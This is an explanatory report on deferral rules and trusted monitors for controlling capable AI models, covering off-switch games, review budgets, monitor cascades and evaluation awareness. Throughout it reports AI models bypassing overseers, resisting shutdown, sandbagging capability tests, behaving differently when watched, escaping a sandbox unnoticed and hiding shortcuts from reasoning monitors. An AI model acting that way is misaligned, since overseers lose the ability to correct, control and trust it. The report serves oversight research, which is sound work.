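The unsure robot should stop asking once about 31% of answers are wrong, and the confident one once about 1.2% are. This is a problem for handing control to a weaker model, because the capable model will usually have better grounds for confidence as it improves, while the trusted model will make mistakes as often as before. Eventually, even a perfectly aligned capable model would have good reason to ignore the trusted one.

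Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for this trade-off. They assume that the robot's beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the human approves with probability $\pi(U)$. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is then

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,P(\text{the human overrules the robot's best guess}).$$

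The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human's approval depends strongly on how good the action is. The second is what is lost when the human overrules the robot for no reason. If the human decides by tossing a coin, the first term is zero and the robot does better without the human. The paper gives the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not let the toddler switch it off.

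Later papers found similar results in more general settings. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot dealing with an imperfect human will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

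Designers could try to make the robot more willing to wait by making it less sure of itself. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, extra uncertainty had this effect but made the robot less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. The robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Neth adds that a robot might not value the human's answer at all. For instance, a robot that gives special weight to the worst outcome may prefer not to ask, because the answer could be misleading.

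### When each side knows something different

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani et al., 2024) shows that a robot may do better by bypassing even a perfectly rational human overseer if each has information the other lacks.

In their example, an AI has some code that deletes files. Only the human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

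| Computer | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the files stay) | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The two do better if the AI runs the older code without asking, because a mistake there would do little harm, and asks only about the newer code, which could crash the computer. The human then knows that a question means newer code, and the average payoff rises to 1.75.

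Garber and colleagues prove that giving the human more information, or the AI less, sometimes makes the AI defer less often. If one side can pass on everything it knows, the other can safely make every decision. But this relies on honest reports, so it helps much less when the capable model's alignment is in doubt.

### Obedience and a wrong idea of what people want

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a long series of orders, works out from them what the human cares about, and then does whatever it thinks would suit the human best. They proved that the ideal robot follows every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, the robot does better by sometimes disobeying, and in the long run it gains more from disobeying a more error-prone human. It also learns more slowly from an error-prone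 human, because the orders are less reliable evidence.

The result changes if the robot's model of what people might want is wrong. In simulations, a robot whose model left out some of the things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and could do worse than one that followed every order. For instance, an agent that gives no weight to backups would treat an order to keep them as a mistake. A robot whose model included extra, irrelevant things was more obedient than it needed to be, but still did better than one that followed every order.

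Milli and colleagues propose a way to test whether a robot's model of what the human wants is missing considerations. The robot always obeys its first ten orders, and checks whether each one makes sense on its own as an attempt to get something the human might want. If the robot's model is good enough, nearly all of the orders should make sense. If many don't, the robot should assume its model is wrong and keep obeying. In the simulations, this recovered much of what the robot with missing considerations had lost. Milli and colleagues recommend erring on the side of obedience until such models are more reliable.

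A deferral rule could use a similar check on a capable model that is honest but mistaken. If the capable model can't explain why the trusted model keeps choosing differently, that may be a reason to hand over control more often. The check could fail on a model that is hiding its aims, because that model could pretend to understand.

These arguments about deference assume that the robot wants what the human wants and is only unsure what that is. The designer doesn't know whether this is true of the capable model. A model with a goal of its own would learn nothing useful from a rejection, and might try to avoid one. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they have to give something up to do so. An agent in a deferral system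 could likewise resist a handover, or provoke one when the trusted model would be easier to exploit. The designer can therefore welcome the capable model's willingness to hand over control, but can't rely on it as the safeguard.

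## A trusted monitor as the deferral rule

A capable model that may be hostile shouldn't decide when to hand over control. In practice, a monitor usually makes that decision. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) note in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that it is now common to use a language model as the monitor. It reads an agent's actions, written reasoning or both, so that the system can block an action before it does harm.

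### From a suspicion score to a handover

A monitor's score becomes a deferral rule once a designer sets a threshold. If $\sigma(x)$ is the score for a proposed action $x$ and $\theta$ is the threshold, then

$$r(x)=1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sigma(x)\geq\theta.$$

The score can be as simple as an average of several 1-to-10 ratings from the monitor, as in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). Designers also choose which parts of the record the monitor sees and how often it gives a score.

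Detection can trigger automated safeguards or human review, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026). In a deferral system, a flag can block the action, have the trusted model redo the step, or send the decision to a person, so it doesn't have to lead to a handover.

The best response depends on $p$, the probability that a flagged action is harmful. Take the failure and harm rates for sensitive tasks from the earlier worked example, treat each action as a separate task, and count a harmful act as 50 failures. The expected costs are then:

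| Response to a flag | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Let the capable model continue | 0.10 + 50*p* |
| Block the action and leave the task undone | 1 |
| Have the trusted model redo it | 0.35 |
| Ask a person who always judges correctly | About 0.10, plus the cost of the review |

When $p$ is above 0.5%, having the trusted model redo the action is better than letting the capable model continue. If few flagged actions are harmful, as in the last row, a person is a better choice than the trusted model when the loss from a review is less than about a quarter of the loss from a failed task. Blocking makes sense mainly when nobody is available to review the action and the trusted model can't do the task safely.

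### Judging an action and performing it

One trusted model could both score the capable model's actions and take over when it flags one, but these jobs need different skills. A model that couldn't plan a database migration might still recognise a command that deletes the backups. Another model might do its own work carefully but miss a dangerous line in someone else's script.

In *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) found a gap of this kind within a single small model, Llama-3.2-1B. To detect *high-stakes* requests, those that could lead to harm, training a *probe* worked better than asking the model for a verdict. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's *activations* (the numbers it computes internally as it processes the request). The activations contained useful information that the model's answers didn't reflect.

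A larger model isn't always a better monitor either. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on records of coding-agent runs, half of which went rogue at a known step. GPT-4.1-mini flagged 103 of the 108 rogue runs, while Claude Opus 4 flagged 100 and cost 50 times as much. Both flagged about 6% of the clean runs.

GPT-4.1-mini's performance also varied with the type of violation. When it caught a run with a destructive action, its flag always came within three steps of the first rogue step. When it caught a run in which the agent gave itself unauthorised access, the flag came that close 72% of the time. Language models generated all of these runs on request, so the results don't show how well a small monitor would judge the plans of a much more capable model.

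A designer should therefore test the trusted model's judgment separately from its ability to do the work. If it judges well but can't do the work, its flags should go to people. A model with poor judgment can still take over if it does the work well, but something else, such as a table of task types, should decide when.

### A million actions, 100 of them harmful

Suppose an agent takes a million actions, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor flags 60% of the harmful actions and 1% of the harmless ones. It therefore flags 60 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones, so only about 0.6% of its flags are right.

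In general, if $\rho$ is the hit rate (the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags), $f$ the false-flag rate and $\pi$ the share of all actions that are harmful, then

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{flag}) = \frac{\rho\pi}{\rho\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

When harm is this rare, reducing false flags helps more than catching more harm. Raising the hit rate from 60% to 100% would bring the share of flags that are correct to 1%, while cutting the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.1% would bring it to nearly 6%.

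If a harmful act is as bad as 50 failures, having the trusted model redo all 10,059 flagged actions is barely worthwhile, because the original 0.6% is just above the 0.5% at which a handover breaks even.

Test sets can understate the share of a monitor's alerts that are false, because they contain far more harm than ordinary use. Felicia and colleagues calculate that 60% of GPT-4.1-mini's alerts would be correct if 8.1% of runs were rogue. If only one run in 10,000 were rogue and the error rates stayed the same, about one alert in 590 would be correct.

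The error rates are also uncertain. On a larger set with 639 clean runs, the same monitor flagged 36% of the clean runs and caught only 62% of the rogue ones. At the 8.1% rogue rate, 13% of its alerts would then be correct, instead of 60%. The researchers consider the smaller set fairer because its runs came from incident templates they had not used during development.

Serious incidents can be much rarer than one in 10,000. After Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The first stage of the search looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. Claude found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious, or one for every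 2.3 million transcripts it reviewed.

People could not have reviewed 9.2 million transcripts. The search also can't show how many incidents both stages missed.

### What a fixed review budget does to the threshold

Suppose a company's staff can review only 1,000 flags per million actions. Nearly all flags are false, so this limits the false-flag rate to about 0.1%. The company has to raise the threshold until the rate is that low, even if the monitor then misses more harm.

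The table shows how many more harmful actions the monitor might miss. It assumes that the monitor's scores for harmless and harmful actions follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced so that the monitor catches 60% of harmful actions when it wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones.

| False-flag rate | Harmful actions found | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 10,000 | 0.6% |
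| 0.1% | 30 | 1,000 | 3% |
| 0.01% | 13 | 100 | 11% |

Cutting the number of reviews from 10,000 to 1,000 halves the number of harmful actions found. The extra 9,000 reviews yield about one more harmful action per 300 reviews, so they are worthwhile only if preventing a harmful action is worth more than 300 reviews.

The trusted model could instead redo the flagged actions that staff have no time to review. In this example, the 9,000 or so flagged actions below the top 1,000 include about 30 harmful ones, or 0.33%. That is below the 0.5% break-even point, so the capable model should keep all 9,000. If a harmful act were as bad as 100 failures, having the trusted model redo an action would be as bad, on average, as 0.40 failures instead of 0.35, because its own harmful acts would also count for more. The break-even point would then be (0.40 − 0.10)/100, or 0.3%, and the trusted model should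 redo them all.

A monitor also has to raise its flags at the right time. Pramod and colleagues define a *harm window* $W$, which runs from the agent's first commitment to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. If $t^*$ is the point at which the monitor first raises a flag, the designer's problem is to choose the monitor and threshold that

$$\text{maximise } P(t^*\in W\mid\text{harmful}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad P(\text{any flag}\mid\text{harmless})\leq\alpha.$$

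In one example, an agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come too late to stop the data from being sent.

Their monitors did well on the usual measures. The best ones scored a harmful record above a harmless one 95% of the time for misuse by users and 99% for prompt injection. But in conversations where users misused the model, all the monitors were poor at raising the first flag within the harm window. A tight review budget could make this worse because it requires a higher threshold, which may delay the flag until the trusted model can no longer recover the situation.

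### Predicting the value of a second opinion

A monitor can also pass its decision to another monitor. A monitor that uses little compute scores every request, and one that uses more, the *expert*, reviews some of them. The capable model keeps the task while the monitors assess how dangerous it is.

McKenzie and colleagues proposed a cascade like this in 2025. As Pona and colleagues describe it, the system collects a batch of requests, scores them with a probe and sends a fixed number to the expert. It chooses the requests whose scores are closest to the middle of the batch, on the theory that the probe is least sure about those. It then averages the two monitors' scores.

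A system with this design can't decide about one request until the rest of the batch arrives, which is impractical for an agent waiting to run a command. It also uses its whole quota of expert calls even when the expert is unlikely to help.

Calibrate-Then-Delegate decides about each request separately and replaces the probe's uncertainty with a *delegation value*,

$$v(x,y) = P_{\text{expert}}(y\mid x) - P_{\text{probe}}(y\mid x),$$

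where $y$ is the correct label and each term is the probability that a monitor gives to it. This applies the case-by-case comparison behind the best deferral rule to two monitors. Nobody knows $y$ when the decision has to be made, so Pona and colleagues trained a second probe to predict the value from the same activations. If the prediction is above a threshold, the system calls the expert and uses its score in place of the first probe's.

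Two test cases show how the methods differ. In one, the first probe correctly classified a clinical note about a wrist scan as low-stakes, but the expert rated it almost certainly high-stakes. The uncertainty method sent the note to the expert, while Calibrate-Then-Delegate kept the correct answer because the second probe predicted that the expert would make the result worse. In the other, a user asked how to damage someone's car, and the first probe classified the request as low-stakes with high confidence. The uncertainty method therefore kept the wrong answer, but Calibrate-Then-Delegate sent the request to the expert, and the expert corrected the mistake.

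### Guarantees for the budget or the error rate

A designer can guarantee either a limit on expert calls or a limit on errors. The procedure is as follows:

1. On one set of labelled cases, estimate how often each candidate threshold calls the expert and how accurate the result is. Drop any threshold that another one beats on both counts.
2. On a separate set, use *Learn then Test* to find the thresholds that meet the chosen limit.
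3. Of the thresholds that pass, pick the one with the best estimate for the other quantity.

The budget version always has a solution, because never calling the expert stays within any budget, but the error version may have none, in which case the procedure returns no threshold.

Pona and colleagues tested the error version on 500 random splits of their data, requiring at least 80% accuracy and allowing a 10% chance of missing that target. Their method missed it in 5.6% of trials, compared with 43.6% for a simpler method that chose a threshold that met the target on the calibration data. But the guarantee made their method more conservative. It returned no threshold in 34% of trials, and in the rest it sent an average of 45% of requests to the expert, compared with 21% for the simpler method.

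The main experiment used requests from four sources, including clinical notes and conversations in which an AI uses tools. The probes read the activations of Llama-3.2-1B, and the expert was Gemma-3-27B. With a budget of 35%, Calibrate-Then-Delegate beat the uncertainty-based cascade by 2.8 percentage points in accuracy and 4.0 points in AUROC, the chance that a high-stakes request scores higher than a low-stakes one. Using the predicted value in the older batch system gave almost the same improvement, so nearly all of the gain came from replacing uncertainty with predicted value as the signal.

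### When the second opinion comes from a weaker monitor

The experiment closest to the trusted-model case used a weak expert, Llama-3.2-1B itself, which was less accurate overall than the probe. At a 35% budget, Calibrate-Then-Delegate still beat the uncertainty-based cascade by 4.4 points of AUROC and 6.6 points of accuracy.

The weak expert had a worse average score than the probe on all four kinds of request, but it did better than the probe, on average, on the requests the method sent to it. The method also stopped calling the expert once doing so was no longer useful. With a budget of 80%, it sent the expert only about 35% of requests, while the older cascade used its whole budget and did worse.

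This suggests that a trusted model that is a mediocre judge can still be useful on some cases, if something else can predict which ones. But in these tests the prediction came from the monitored model's activations. If that model's alignment is in doubt, the designer has to check that its activations still mean the same thing when it misbehaves. Pona and colleagues acknowledge that probes can learn misleading patterns from their training data.

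The guarantee would also need to change before anyone could use it for rare harms. About half of the test requests were high-stakes, so 80% accuracy was well above the roughly 50% that a monitor would get by never flagging anything. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, that same monitor is 99.99% accurate. A designer would do better to set separate limits on the share of harmful actions missed and the share of harmless ones flagged. Certifying the limit on missed harms takes many examples of harmful actions.

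### When a cheap first stage costs more than it saves

Felicia and colleagues tested a cascade that first checked each step against 847 text patterns associated with security problems. This check settled 74.2% of the steps, and GPT-4.1-mini judged the other 25.8%. The cascade reduced the cost of monitoring from $0.30 to about $0.08 per 1,000 steps. The table compares the cascade with its two parts.

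| Monitor | Rogue runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Detected rogue runs flagged within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text patterns alone | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% |
| Cascade | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% |

The last column excludes flags that came before the agent had done anything wrong. The text patterns often matched harmless code early in a run, so the timing of their flags was no better than chance.

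The cascade did badly because its first stage could raise a flag without calling GPT-4.1-mini, so the first stage's confident mistakes went uncorrected. The average run had about 13 steps, so 1,000 steps of clean work is about 79 runs. On those runs, the cascade would save 22 cents but raise about 31 more false flags, which is less than one cent saved for each extra flag that someone has to review or the trusted model has to handle.

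A safer design would let the first stage clear a step or pass it on, but never flag it. Anthropic's search of its transcripts worked this way. If the two monitors in the table made independent errors, this design would flag about 82% of rogue runs and 4% of clean ones. But it would save much less, because the text patterns would pass on more than three-quarters of the clean runs. The first stage is useful only if it can clear most harmless work without missing much harm.

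### Permit, restrict or reward

So far the monitor has only allowed or blocked actions. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) compares this with giving the monitor more power. As in the previous section's example, the strong actor knows the right action $\theta$, between 0 and 1, but aims for $\theta+b$.

The weak monitor doesn't know $\theta$ and can't do the job itself. It does know the actor's bias $b$, perhaps from reading the actor's reasoning, so it has the skill of judging without the skill of performing. It may also have a bias $w$ of its own. The human can give it one of three powers:

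- *Permit or block.* The monitor either lets the actor choose freely or imposes the fixed action 1/2, which has an average loss of 1/12.
- *Choose the allowed actions.* The monitor can set a limit, such as a cap on how high the actor may go.
- *Set the rewards.* The monitor can reward lower or higher actions. The reward $-2(b-w)a$ for action $a$ makes the actor choose $\theta+w$, which is exactly what the monitor wants.

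If the monitor has no bias, giving it more power never makes the human worse off. With an actor bias of 0.3, the human's average loss is 0.083 if the monitor can only permit or block, 0.054 if it chooses which actions to allow, and zero if it sets the rewards.

A biased monitor changes the comparison. The table gives the human's loss when the monitor has a bias of 0.1.

| Actor's bias | Permit or block | Choose the allowed actions | Set the rewards |
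|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.0027 | 0.0100 |
| 0.3 | 0.0900 | 0.0633 | 0.0100 |

When the actor is unbiased, a monitor that can do more than permit or block does damage by steering the actor towards the monitor's own preference, for example by forbidding every action below 0.2. When the actor is biased, a monitor that can only permit or block is too lenient. The human would do better to block this actor, since the fixed action loses 0.083, but the monitor permits the actor because the monitor shares part of its bias.

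The best power to give the monitor therefore depends on how likely the actor is to be biased. If the actor has either no bias or a bias of 0.3, permitting or blocking is best when the chance of bias is below about 9%. Choosing the allowed actions is best between 9% and 12%, and setting the rewards is best above 12%.

A better fallback also makes blocking more attractive. If the previous section's trusted model is ready to take over, an unbiased monitor should block the actor once the actor's bias exceeds 0.144, rather than 0.289.

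Bergemann and colleagues also show how to use a monitor whose bias is unknown but limited. The human offers the monitor a menu of reward schemes, each of which cancels a particular bias in the actor. If the monitor picks the wrong scheme, the actor sometimes takes an extreme action that is bad for both the human and the monitor, so the monitor always picks the right one. In theory, this gives the human a perfect result.

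The deterrent would be risky in practice because it also punishes honest errors. Suppose the monitor has a bias of at most 0.1 and underestimates the actor's bias by 0.05. The actor then takes the extreme action in 5% of cases, and the average loss is about eight times what it would be without the deterrent. For an agent with access to a database, using the deterrent would mean deliberately leaving a disastrous option open.

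### When evaluations can screen out misaligned models

The same paper examines whether capability tests can help a designer decide how much freedom to give a model. A model can fail a test on purpose, but it can't pass one beyond its ability. The designer sets a cap on the model's actions based on its test result, and the best cap is tighter for a more biased model.

If more capable models are less biased, then under one of the paper's formulas a model with capability 0.8 should have a cap of 0.80, and one with capability 1 a cap of 0.90. The weaker model can't pass for the stronger one, which has nothing to gain by hiding its capability. The designer does as well as if they knew each model's bias, because passing a hard test is also evidence of good alignment.

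If more capable models are more biased, another of the formulas gives ideal caps of 0.78 for the weaker model and 0.70 for the stronger one. The stronger model would then get more freedom by deliberately doing badly on the tests. The designer can do no better than set the same cap for every model, so the tests are useless for setting caps.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for the case where capability determines bias exactly. The second result more closely fits the situation of a designer who worries that the most capable models are also the hardest to align. Capability tests can still show what a model can do, but their results shouldn't decide how often the deferral rule leaves it in control.

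### A model that behaves differently when watched or tested

Most guarantees for a deferral rule assume that the capable model behaves the same way in tests and in use. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), the institute also found that models sometimes behave differently when monitored.

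A model that suspects it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave better as a result, but if it does, the tests provide much weaker evidence of safety. A thousand tests without a harmful action normally show with 95% confidence that the rate of harmful actions is below about 0.3%. If the model always behaves safely on the 96% of tests that it recognises, only about 40 of the thousand provide any evidence, and the upper limit rises to about 7.5%.

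Nobody has published a good estimate of how large this effect is. Anthropic's investigators found internal signs in 43% of Claude Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. In October, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that Anthropic and UK AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the evaluation.

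A model may also behave worse because it thinks it is in a test. During a UK AISI evaluation, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often reasoned, without good grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Test results can therefore overestimate or underestimate the harm in ordinary use, so a designer can't correct them by always adjusting in the same direction.

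The table shows which guarantees survive.

| Guarantee | If behaviour depends on being watched or tested |
|---|---|
| A limit on errors or harm, set on test cases | Fails, because the tests measure different behaviour |
| A limit on errors from Calibrate-Then-Delegate | Fails if the activations or the correct labels change |
| A limit on expert calls or handovers | May fail, but the company can count them in use and enforce a hard cap |
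| Rejectron's limit on errors with new requests | Fails if the label is whether the model handles a request safely; can hold if it is whether a particular action is harmful |
| A Simplex switch with a known recoverable region | Holds, because the proof assumes nothing about the complex controller's goal |

Monitoring can also prevent harm by deterrence. If an agent behaves well only because it believes a monitor is watching, the monitor may go a year without correctly flagging anything. A company that then switches it off to save money would remove the reason for the good behaviour. To find out whether the monitor is still needed, the company would have to compare the agent's work when it believes it is watched with its work when it believes it is not, without the agent realising that it is being tested.

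The monitor's signal can also weaken. Taylor and colleagues report that many of the properties that make models easy to monitor are declining, some faster than they expected. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing down any working, while the previous best was about six minutes. A monitor that reads written reasoning has less evidence when the model needs to write less. In one simulated test, Claude Mythos 5.2 usually refused to try to escape from a weak sandbox, but it escaped unnoticed in 45% of the runs in which it tried (about 16% of all runs). Earlier models did so in less than 15% of their attempts.

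Developers can damage this signal by accident. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. So a monitor that relied on open admissions could have caught at most 89% of the shortcuts before the penalty and 64% after it.

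A company that saw only the monitor's flags might have concluded that the model had improved by 61% and lowered the deferral rate just as the monitor was missing more. To avoid this, the company should keep the monitor's scores out of the capable model's training. It should also measure the hit rate again after every update, using cases where it knows what the model did without relying on the model's own account.
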